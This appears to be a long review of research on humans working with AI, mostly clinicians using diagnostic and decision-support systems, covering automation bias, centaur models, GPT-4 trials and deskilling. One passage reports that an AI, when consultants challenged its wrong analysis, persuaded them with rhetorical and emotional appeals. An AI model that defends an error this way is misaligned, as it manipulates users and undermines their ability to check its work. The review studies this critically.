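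Two popular remedies, explaining the AI's output and showing its confidence, made no detectable difference to how far human-AI pairs fell short of their better member working alone. A doctor who reads why the software suspects sepsis may feel better informed, but on this evidence she would not necessarily make better use of the advice.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is one reason that human-AI pairs underperform. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999, *Does automation bias decision-making?*) gave some participants a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was highly but not perfectly reliable. Other participants had only the instruments, which were always correct. Participants with the computer missed events that it failed to flag, and sometimes followed a wrong recommendation even though the instruments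 contradicted it. Those without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose whether a payment would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

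In the algebra of review, automation bias lowers c, the share of the machine's errors that a reviewer corrects, and algorithm aversion raises f, the share of correct outputs that she overturns. The same person can show both. A docter who has just seen the sepsis software make an absurd suggestion might reject its next good one, then approve a bad one at the end of a long shift. Telling her to trust the software more, or less, would fix one problem but worsen the other.

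Researchers may need to repeat some of this work for chatbots. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that the classic effects of automation were observed in trained operators doing limited jobs, whereas anyone can now ask a chatbot to do almost any mental task from start to finish. The effects might persist, grow or change under these new conditions.

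### Whether people can learn when to trust an AI

A bird expert has had years to discover which birds she confuses, but participants in most of these experiments had no comparable chance to learn about the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers and found that a typical study had one session and no practice trials, and that the median number of tasks was 30. Only 10 of the studies had any conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

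Pairs with this feedback did slightly better than the stronger member (g = 0.12), and pairs without it did slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its output, with a g of 0.30 for pairs with feedback and −0.31 for pairs without it. Averaging the two groups would hide this difference, which may be why explanations seemed to have no effect in the original analysis. An explanation can sound convincing whether the AI is right or wrong, and people may need to see the outcomes to tell which kinds of explanation to believe.

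None of the 74 studies varied feedback alone, so something else about the studies that provided it could explain the difference. The result for feedback with explanations also rests on only 24 comparisons. The algorithm aversion experiments are another reason for caution, because seeing a model's results made people less willing to use it even when it was better than the human. However, those participants made a choice about future forecasts, whereas people who work with an AI case by case can learn to follow it on some cases and not others. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had records of individual trials, people learned to align with a better AI over time if the task gave them informative signals.

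Hospitals would struggle to reproduce the favourable conditions because feedback on a ward is slow. They could still train doctors on old cases with known outcomes, including some that the software got wrong.

### Dividing the work in advance

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the human received the AI's input and made the final decision. The −0.23 therefore mostly reflects the use of AI as an adviser. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work between human and AI beforehand.

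| Task | Who did what | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing patients' movements in physical therapy | Therapists corrected the features the AI used, then the AI made the assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Classifying images | The AI kept the images on which it was more confident than it expected the human to be | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Summarizing posts | The AI wrote a draft and a human edited it | 5.8 out of 7 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

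In the first two experiments, the pair beat an AI that was already better than the human, which advisory systems usually failed to do. The therapists contributed what they knew about a patient without having to decide whether to overrule the final answer. The image classification experiment divided cases between the human and the AI, so the human never had to judge the AI's work. Editing a draft failed, perhaps because the AI was a much weaker writer than the human and its draft influenced the editor. Three experiments are too few to settle the matter, and the confidence interval for their average effect (g = 0.22) ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

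Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, reviewed later experiments with generative AI and also found that pairs came closer to complementarity when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. But they examined many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

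People who can use a chatbot as they like divide the work with it in very different ways. In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment they first reported in the working paper *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators* (2025). The 244 participants, all consultants at Boston Consulting Group, could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. According to Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, each consultant read interview notes and business data about three brands of a fictional company, then wrote a memo recommending one brand for investment. The researchers scored whether the recommendation was correct and how persuasive the memo was.

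The researchers identified three styles of work from nearly 5,000 exchanges between consultants and the AI. Cyborgs, 60% of the consultants, used the AI throughout, arguing with it and asking it to check its results. Centaurs, 14%, did the main analysis themselves and used the AI for specific jobs. One centaur asked how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in a spreadsheet. Self-automators, 27%, gave the AI the data and instructions and accepted most of what it wrote. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that 44% of the self-automators changed nothing in the AI's output.

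These "centaurs" worked less closely with the AI than centaurs in chess, who worked with an engine on every move. The cyborgs were more like the chess players. But the centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Centaurs and cyborgs wrote about equally persuasive memos, and self-automators wrote less persuasive ones.

Candelon and colleagues recommend the centaur style for high-stakes decisions that require accuracy. The experiment gives only weak support for that advice because the consultants chose their own styles. There were about 34 centaurs, and they may have been better analysts to begin with, or more confident because they already had an idea of the answer. Randomly assigning people to each style could show whether the style itself helps. The comparison also included only people who had the AI, so it doesn't establish that centaurs were more accurate than GPT-4 alone.

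Some cyborgs asked the AI to check its work, as careful users are supposed to do, but were persuaded by its confident defence of a wrong answer. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, describes a study that found the same problem and calls it "persuasion bombing". When consultants challenged an analysis, the AI didn't reconsider but responded with more arguments, including appeals to its credibility and to the user's emotions. That study also involved 244 consultants from the same firm, so it is probably not independent evidence.

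Newer models may respond differently when challenged. Even so, asking a program whether it is sure is a poor check, because the reply comes from the same program that may have made the error. A doctor who doubts a sepsis alert would do better to examine the patient or order another test.

The consultants had professional standing and knew that researchers were watching, both of which might have encouraged them to check the AI's work. More than a quarter still handed over nearly the whole task. Walsh reports that the researchers think the share could be higher in ordinary offices. All 244 consultants were formally humans in the loop, since no memo went to the imaginary chief executive until a person submitted it.

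### Whether the pattern holds with newer models

In the 2024 analysis, pairs seemed to be improving relative to their better member. The effect size (g) for that comparison rose from −0.56 in studies published in 2020 to 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues called this a possible sign of progress, but the 2022 and 2023 figures are too uncertain to show that pairs had outperformed their better members.

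The evidence on generative AI does not continue that trend. *AutoAnalysis*, released in October 2026, covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35). Excluding eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to −0.20. Most researchers were still testing whether AI helps people, and only 171 comparisons (about 9%) included the score for the AI alone that is needed to tell whether people improve on it.

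AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each of three stages. These checks could have missed some of the agents' errors, but such errors are unlikely to have reproduced the pattern that humans found by hand in a different set of studies.

The analysis does not show what happens with the best models of December 2026, because it includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take months or years to appear, and does not break down the results by model. *ChatBench* (2025) gives a reason to expect the gap between pairs and AI to widen as models improve. It compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model, on questions that included mathematics and moral scenarios. Working alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate. When people used the models, the difference shrank to 9 points if they went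 straight to the AI and 5 points if they answered on their own first. Users often worded questions less clearly than the test did, and they sometimes noticed the AI's mistakes, which were more common with the weaker model.

On those figures, switching to the better model would improve the AI's own answers by 25 points but people's answers by at most 9. People would do better with the new model but fall further short of what it achieves alone. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking results point the same way, since with a leading model of mid-2026 the best mix of human and machine was barely more accurate than full automation. The pattern therefore probably still holds for decisions where the AI is clearly better, and there are more of these as models improve. These experiments give less reason to expect a loss when people have information the model lacks.

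### Rare errors and real stakes

Many participants were crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. They had little reason to care about a fake hotel review, and their careers didn't depend on their answers. The 2024 analysis found no significant difference between crowdworkers and others, or between experts and non-experts, but in *AutoAnalysis* crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants. Experiments with clinicians better show whether professional knowledge changes the result.

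Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure. A referee of an early version of the 2024 paper objected that people insist on human involvement in high-stakes settings because they worry about rare failures, even when the algorithm is better on average (*Peer Review Information*, Nature Human Behaviour). Vaccaro and colleagues accept this in the published paper and suggest measures that give more weight to more serious errors.

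Short experiments are poorly suited to testing whether people prevent these rare failures. Suppose a program makes a potentially fatal error on 1 patient in 1,000, and 100 participants each review the same 30 randomly chosen cases. The experiment produces 3,000 judgments, but there is a 97% chance that none of the 30 cases contains such an error. In that case, it can measure how often people overrule the program when it is right, but not whether they catch the potentially fatal errors.

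## The centaur model in medicine and experiments with clinicians

Clinicians' years of training might make them better partners for an AI system than the crowdworkers in many laboratory experiments. Researchers have tested this mainly with written cases, in which a doctor reads about a patient and writes down a diagnosis. Comparing the results requires care because medical researchers use "centaur" to mean two different things.

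### A doctor with an adviser, or a single model

In medicine, a centaur is usually a doctor who gets advice from an AI and makes the final decision. For example, the software suggests an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis, and the doctor signs the order or chooses another drug. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, points out that this human-in-the-loop model assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

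Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, use "centaur" to mean a single model that learns from both data and human intuition. They compare a human in the loop to a business partner, who may or may not listen to the other partner, and their centaur to a merger of two companies.

They call the process behind such a merger symbiotic learning. The model learns from both ordinary data and recorded subjective judgments, such as people's opinions, preferences or decisions. These judgments directly affect the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Developers limit this effect because intuition can mislead. A pathologist who labels images to train a program doesn't create a centaur in this sense, because she supplies correct answers rather than her intuition. Delegation by case doesn't either, because the human's judgment never enters the model.

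Once built, such a model can run without any human. A hospital could let it issue orders that no doctor sees and still call it a human-algorithm centaur. The model would draw on what experts thought about past patients, but nobody would look at the new patient, notice that she is turning grey or take responsibility for the decision. Evidence that a merged model predicts well therefore does not show that a doctor should approve each order.

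The definition is also very broad. Saghafian and Idan argue that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, owe much of their success to becoming centaurs, because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. By that standard, OpenAI's GPT-4 is close to a centaur even when no doctor is using it, which most medical researchers would call "AI alone".

### Predicting which transplant patients will return

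Saghafian and Idan's main medical example is a study by Orfanoudaki, Saghafian and colleagues (2022), *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, which Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues later revised under the same title. The task was to predict which transplant patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. The data came from 1,537 people who received a kidney, liver or heart at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona between 2015 and 2018. About two-thirds received a kidney, and 23% of all patients returned in that time.

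The researchers first trained an ordinary machine-learning algorithm on three-quarters of the patients and tested it on the rest, repeating this with five random splits. Its AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks risks, was 84.0%. This means it had an 84.0% chance of giving a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who returned than to one who did not. Guessing would score 50%.

They then surveyed 38 of the hospital's clinicians, 26 of them doctors. Each reviewed up to five patients using the same information as the algorithm, and placed each patient's risk in a band such as 10–20%. After seeing the algorithm's prediction, the clinicians could revise their estimates. The survey produced 125 evaluations of 83 patients.

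To bring these judgments into the algorithm, the researchers fitted a formula to the clinicians' first estimates, using a weighted sum of six items: age, body mass index, history of diabetes, two measures of blood sugar, and creatinine, which reflects kidney function. They used the formula to calculate what an expert would probably have said about each of the 1,537 patients, most of whom no expert had reviewed. They then added this estimate to each patient's record and retrained the algorithm. If x is the patient's record and l(x) is the formula's estimate, the centaur is a model q(x, l(x)) that receives both.

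| | AUC | Patients classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 86.4% | 88.1% |
| Algorithm | 84.0% | 86.8% |
| Formula that imitates the experts | 57.1% | 75.6% |

The centaur model ranked first, but its gain of 1.3 percentage points in accuracy was small, equal to about five more patients classified correctly in each test set of about 384. The experts' formula was less accurate than simply predicting that no patient would return, which would have been correct 77% of the time.

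Dean and colleagues explain that the experts' poor predictions could improve a good algorithm because they were almost unrelated to the algorithm's own. They therefore contributed something different, which the centaur learned to use when it helped. Dean and colleagues also prove, for a simpler type of model, that the benefit depends on the part of the human's estimate that the algorithm could not have reproduced from its existing data. But the experts' formula gave the algorithm no new facts, since all six items were already in the record. The gain probably arose because the formula supplied a ready-made combination of measurements that the algorithm would otherwise have needed more patients to discover. Researchers could check this by replacing the formula with a simple risk score from a textbook. If the gain remained, the experts' intuition would have little to do with it.

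The survey also gives little sign that the experts could spot the patients whom the algorithm missed. Before seeing its predictions, they rated the risk higher than the algorithm did in 29% of their evaluations of patients who returned, but in 62% of their evaluations of patients who did not.

The study excluded much of what the clinicians knew, so its results don't show that their knowledge is useless. Orfanoudaki and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians often act on what they see or hear when they meet a patient, and none of that was in the records. Having experts examine each patient before giving an estimate would test human intuition better, but the hospital would then need an expert for every prediction.

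The same survey tested the other kind of centaur, a clinician with an AI adviser, and the result was much worse. The clinicians' AUC rose from 55% to 61% when they saw the algorithm's predictions. The algorithm alone scored 89% on the same patients. On average, the clinicians moved only 36% of the way from their own estimate to the algorithm's.

Transplant specialists moved 54% of the way, and their AUC rose from 65% to 88%. Hormone and diabetes specialists moved 26% of the way, and their AUC rose only from 51% to 52%. Medical Economics summarizes a 2026 argument in JAMA that distrust of algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts. In this survey, the transplant specialists were the most willing to take the algorithm's advice, but there were only about 12 of them, and each reviewed only patients with the organ they specialized in.

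Saghafian and Idan also claim that physicians are more willing to consider advice from a centaur than from a pure algorithm, because it resembles their own thinking. The survey can't establish this, because the researchers built the centaur from participants' answers, so participants saw only the ordinary algorithm's predictions.

### The projected cut in readmissions

Orfanoudaki and colleagues estimate that the centaur could reduce readmissions by 26.4%. This is a projection from old records, and no patient's treatment changed.

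To calculate the 26.4% reduction in readmissions, they assumed that the hospital would keep every patient with a predicted risk above 30%, about a quarter of the total, for one more day and control their blood sugar. They replaced these patients' blood sugar readings from the last 24 hours with the average for all patients and ran the algorithm again. The overall readmission rate fell from 23.0% to 16.9%. The same algorithm therefore both chose the patients and estimated how well the treatment would work.

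The projection's main weakness is that it treats high blood sugar, a predictor of readmission, as a cause. An infection can raise a patient's blood sugar and also bring her back to hospital, and insulin would not cure the infection. Too much insulin can also make blood sugar dangerously low, and low blood sugar also predicted readmission in the same data. The projection also assumes that clinicians act on every warning, but the clinicians surveyed said in 40% of cases that they would change nothing if they knew a patient was at high risk.

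The 26.4% figure, even if accurate, compares care guided by an algorithm with care that uses none, so it does not measure the value of human intuition. Dean and colleagues' later version includes a simulation that is closer to real use. Simulated doctors improve from an AUC of 55% to 74% when they see the centaur's predictions, but the centaur alone scores 84%.

A trial would have to assign patients at random to usual care, care guided by the ordinary algorithm, or care guided by the centaur. It would count how many patients returned to hospital or died, how many had dangerously low blood sugar, and how many extra days they spent in hospital. If the effect is as large as projected, a trial comparing the centaur with usual care would need about 675 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is nearly three years of transplants at this hospital. Showing that the centaur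 beats the ordinary algorithm would probably take far more patients, since the two make similar predictions.

### Doctors and GPT-4 on written cases

In the best-known experiment on doctors using a chatbot, the chatbot barely improved their scores, and it did much better alone than they did with its help. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, conducted in late 2023, in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the others had only those sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

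These percentages are scores for written answers, not the share of patients diagnosed correctly. Graders marked each case out of 19 points, with 15 for listing three plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against each, and only four for the final diagnosis and next steps. An LLM can produce thorough lists in seconds, while a doctor in a hurry may leave out something she knows. The researchers had also refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, while the doctors had to write their own. GPT-4's 92% came from only three runs through the cases, so its estimated 16-point lead over unaided doctors has a confidence interval from 2 to 30 points.

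Still, the doctors gained little from access to a program that could have raised their scores considerably. Some of the same researchers suspected that the way doctors used the chatbot was to blame. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to work through each case separately from the doctor, then list where the two agreed and disagreed and critique each diagnosis. They tested this setup on the same six cases with 70 physicians. The AI gave its opinion first in one group, and the doctor did in the other.

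| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI's opinion | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did clearly better than doctors without AI. GPT-4's own median score was slightly lower than in the earlier trial, 89.5% against 92%, so a better model doesn't explain the gain. Everett and colleagues credit the new way of working. The doctors also had more practice with chatbots than those in the earlier trial, which may have helped.

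The trial had no separate group without AI. The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who later got a second opinion, so part of their improvement could have come from looking at the case again. A fairer comparison would give another group the same extra time with a textbook or a colleague.

Doctors working with the AI did not beat the AI alone. The differences between them were not statistically significant, but with only 30 answers from the AI alone, the trial can't show that they were equal. After a second opinion from the AI, doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases but fell in 8%.

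When the doctor goes first, she forms her own view before the AI can influence it, but in this trial her answers influenced the AI, even though it had instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's suggestions included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen her answers, but only 3% of the time when it went first. A second opinion that repeats the first is less likely to catch a mistake. A hospital could avoid this by running the AI on the case before it receives the doctor's answers, and showing her its opinion only after she has given her own.

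A human reviewer can catch an AI's errors. In one exchange, the AI reported that a patient had a fever, and a doctor objected that the case did not say so. The patient had felt feverish, but his temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold for fever. The AI accepted the correction.

### When the advice is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested how bad advice from a language model affects doctors' diagnoses. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. In mid-2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations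 for three of the cases.

Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to consult the AI, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

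Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to that label, and the trial's design leaves room for doubt. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial did not measure how the physicians would have done without it. Suppose a doctor would score 75% alone and 85% with good advice. If she recognized and ignored bad advice, she would still score 10 points lower than a colleague with good advice, despite showing no automation bias. Some of the 14-point loss could therefore come from the lack of good advice. A doctor may also check a wrong recommendation carefully and find it plausible, which is a mistake but not blind acceptance. A third group without AI would have helped to separate these explanations.

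The cause matters less to a hospital than the result, which is that clinicians did much worse with bad advice than with good advice, despite training and the freedom to ignore the AI. But a program that is badly wrong in half of its cases is unusual, so the size of this gap doesn't predict the effect of a real program.

An earlier experiment with mammograms provides stronger evidence that wrong advice misleads specialists. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had written but presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

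| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Machine error rate above which review helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

Losing the machine's help is unlikely to explain such large falls alone, because that would mean even the very experienced radiologists could rate fewer than half of these mammograms correctly on their own. The last column applies the algebra of review to these results. An inexperienced radiologist would improve on a machine only if it were wrong more than half the time, and a very experienced one only if it were wrong in more than 28% of cases, which would still make it a very poor machine. Experience helped a good deal, but not enough to make these radiologists useful reviewers of an accurate system.

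Doctors don't always follow bad advice from an AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which LLM explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI defended a wrong answer convincingly. The results may differ from those of the mammogram study because the tasks differ. A doctor can check a written argument against what she knows about a disease, whereas a mammogram rating often depends on a visual impression that a suggestion can easily change.

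### Clinicians, AI and pairs across many studies

The results of single experiments depend heavily on the cases and the program, so reviews of many studies are a better guide to the usual result. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 52 studies in clinical settings. It found that medical AI could improve clinicians' performance (augmentation), but it did not find complementarity. According to Medical Economics, teams of clinicians and AI did no better than the AI alone or than whichever of the two was stronger.

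This is close to what Vaccaro and colleagues found across all kinds of tasks, so professional training doesn't seem to remove the problem. But an average can hide tasks on which pairs succeed. For example, specialists reduced a real AI's errors when they reviewed its classifications of growths in the bowel. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and also found mixed results. It was often unclear why a tool had helped in one study and not in another.

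It may work better to have clinicians assist the AI than to have the AI assist clinicians. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, a news report, covers a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which input from physicians improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. The physical therapists played a similar role when they corrected the features that an AI used to assess their patients.

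Other researchers compare doctors directly with AI instead of testing the two together. In a study published in *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 series, 2024 models that reason at length before answering. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) cites their work among several studies in which LLMs matched or outperformed physicians on fixed cases. In one of these studies, an AI system chose the correct diagnosis more often than senior physicians at specific points in complex emergency cases.

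AMIE, a Google DeepMind system that ran on the PaLM 2 model, had to question patients itself. The patients were actors who typed their answers. According to *Beyond autonomy*, an opinion article, AMIE did better than primary care physicians on 30 of 32 criteria for diagnostic conversations. The comparison probably exaggerated AMIE's lead, because typing suits a chatbot better than it suits doctors, who normally see and hear their patients.

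These models are well behind those of December 2026, so the results probably understate what AI can now do on written cases. But the results don't show whether a doctor would improve on the AI, because an AI can beat doctors on average and still miss cases that they would catch.

*Beyond autonomy* concludes that medicine needs AI teammates instead of autonomous AI doctors. As evidence, it cites a Stanford study in which combining the best individual AI agents lowered diagnostic accuracy from 77.4% to 67.7%. This result is a reason for caution about autonomous systems made of several agents, but also about teams in general. A team of strong members can still perform poorly, and adding a doctor doesn't automatically solve that.

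### What written cases leave out

In a written case, someone has already examined the patient. Goh and colleagues' cases included the history, physical examination findings and test results. The researchers also replaced some telltale medical terms with plain descriptions, so that "livedo reticularis" became "purple, red, lacy rash". On a ward, someone first has to examine the patient and notice the rash. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their trial assumed this work had already been done, and add that LLMs may have an advantage on written cases because their training data often include similar ones.

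Real records also have gaps. The clinicians in the transplant survey named several things the data left out, including whether patients took their medicine and what support they had at home. A doctor can ask about these, but only if she realizes they are missing. A chatbot that questions the patient can also ask, but a program that only reads the record can't. Experiments in which everyone receives the same complete summary can't show who would be better at finding the missing facts.

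*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a more realistic experiment. An AI system listened to simulated consultations and made suggestions while physicians were still asking questions and forming their first ideas. The researchers saw signs of overreliance here too. Advice this early could affect which questions a doctor asks, and therefore what she learns about the patient.

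A written case also ends when the doctor submits an answer, whereas a doctor treating a real sepsis patient can start an antibiotic, see the blood test results the next day and change the drug. Some wrong first diagnoses do little harm because someone soon corrects them, while others persist because everybody involved trusts them. A score for the first answer counts both kinds of error the same, so it doesn't measure whether AI makes doctors quicker or slower to change their minds.

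The GPT-4 trials probably favoured the doctors in some ways, because participants spent around ten minutes on each case with no other patients waiting. A tired doctor on a crowded ward might do worse alone and so gain more from the AI, but she would also have less time to check its answers.

Treatment depends on the patient's wishes as well as the diagnosis. A woman with sepsis may want antibiotics but refuse intensive care, or accept a less effective drug because another once made her very ill. The 19-point marking scheme gave no points for asking patients what they wanted. This gap extends beyond the GPT-4 trials. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025 and found that most of the evidence concerned interpreting diagnostic information, with much less on treatment decisions.

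## Trials with patients and the dispute over autonomous medical AI

Written cases can test diagnosis, but they can't show whether patients end up healthier. Three randomized trials in real care come closer to showing this. In Sweden, an AI system decided how many radiologists would read each breast scan. In Kenya, one advised clinicians during consultations. At Stanford, one helped people with diabetes adjust their own insulin. The results are relevant to a dispute that began in August 2026, when an article in the medical journal JAMA argued that AI working alone will probably give better care than doctors who use AI.

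### Breast screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every scan. The MASAI trial tested an AI system that sorted scans into those needing one reading and those needing two, and also helped radiologists spot cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the results for nearly 106,000 women, half of whom were randomly assigned to AI-supported screening.

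A radiologist still read every scan, so the AI could not clear a woman by itself, but it alone decided whether her scan got a second reader.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening that found nothing, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. Radiologists missed some of these cancers, and others grew after the scan.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
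|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers over 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI would raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. That rules out an increase of more than 20% but doesn't establish a decrease.

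The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer, but most of it came from extra cancers found at screening, and much less from a drop in the number that surfaced later. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, fell only from about 93 to 82. Some of the extra cancers might have become dangerous after the trial ended, so finding them early could save lives, but others might never have caused harm. Telling these apart would require following the women for longer.

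MASAI is good evidence that a screening programme can use AI to cut radiologists' workload without missing many more cancers. It cannot show whether the remaining radiologist improves on the AI, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. It also cannot separate the benefit of the AI sorting the scans from the benefit of it helping radiologists read them.

### An adviser in Kenyan clinics

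In the Kenyan trial, the AI checked the clinicians' work. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, covers 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Much of the care there comes from clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and analysed results for 9,347 patients seen between April and July 2025.

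The assistant read what the officer entered in the patient's record and offered advice without being asked. It showed a red alert when it classified an entry as wrong or harmful. The officer could ignore both the advice and the alerts, so the assistant had no control over the officer's decisions.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without. These raw figures partly compare different clinics, since one clinic contributed 90 patients with AI and 585 without, while another contributed 1,088 with and 401 without. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, that is between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is unlikely,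 but the results are consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

Experts reviewed 2,000 of the records. The odds that they found the diagnosis appropriate, the treatment plan appropriate or the note thorough were each about 1.7 times as high when the officer had AI. Agweyu and colleagues treat this as evidence of better care, but it might also mean that officers wrote fuller notes because the software was reading them. The trial found no clear change in how well officers prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in how often they diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the AI model cost about 4 cents.

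Officers often did not fully follow good advice in the red alerts. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel judged the officer's response unjustified in 72% of cases.

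Even following the AI's advice every time might not have changed the main result much, because about 98% of patients recovered without a treatment failure anyway. The clinics already had regular audits and feedback, which probably left less to improve. Deaths and hospital admissions were too rare to compare, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other. Detecting a modest difference in such events could take a trial of more than 100,000 patients.

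### Insulin doses at home

The trial with the most independent AI was also by far the smallest. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, recruited 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust long-acting insulin. Some used a voice assistant that helped them adjust the dose at home, and the others had standard care. The assistant's users reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, whereas fewer than half of the standard-care group had reached it by day 56. The assistant's users also kept to their insulin better (83% against 50%).

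That is a very large difference for such a small trial. The most likely explanation is that the assistant was always available, whereas a patient in standard care may wait weeks between contacts with a clinic. If so, the AI did better because it adjusted the dose more often, and it need not have chosen any single dose better than a doctor would. A nurse who phoned every day might have done just as well, though few clinics could afford one.

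The trial provides little evidence about safety. If the assistant caused a dangerous drop in blood sugar in 1 of every 100 users, there would be an 85% chance that no such case occurred among 16 people. The trial also had no group in which a doctor reviewed the assistant's advice, so it cannot show whether supervision would have helped or only delayed treatment.

### Colonoscopy after AI

Doctors who use AI may gradually get worse at working without it. A trial that compares doctors with and without AI can miss this effect, called deskilling. The main direct evidence for it comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors who find adenomas in more of their patients prevent more cancers and deaths.

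*Augmentation or erosion* reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres. The researchers counted only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second period.

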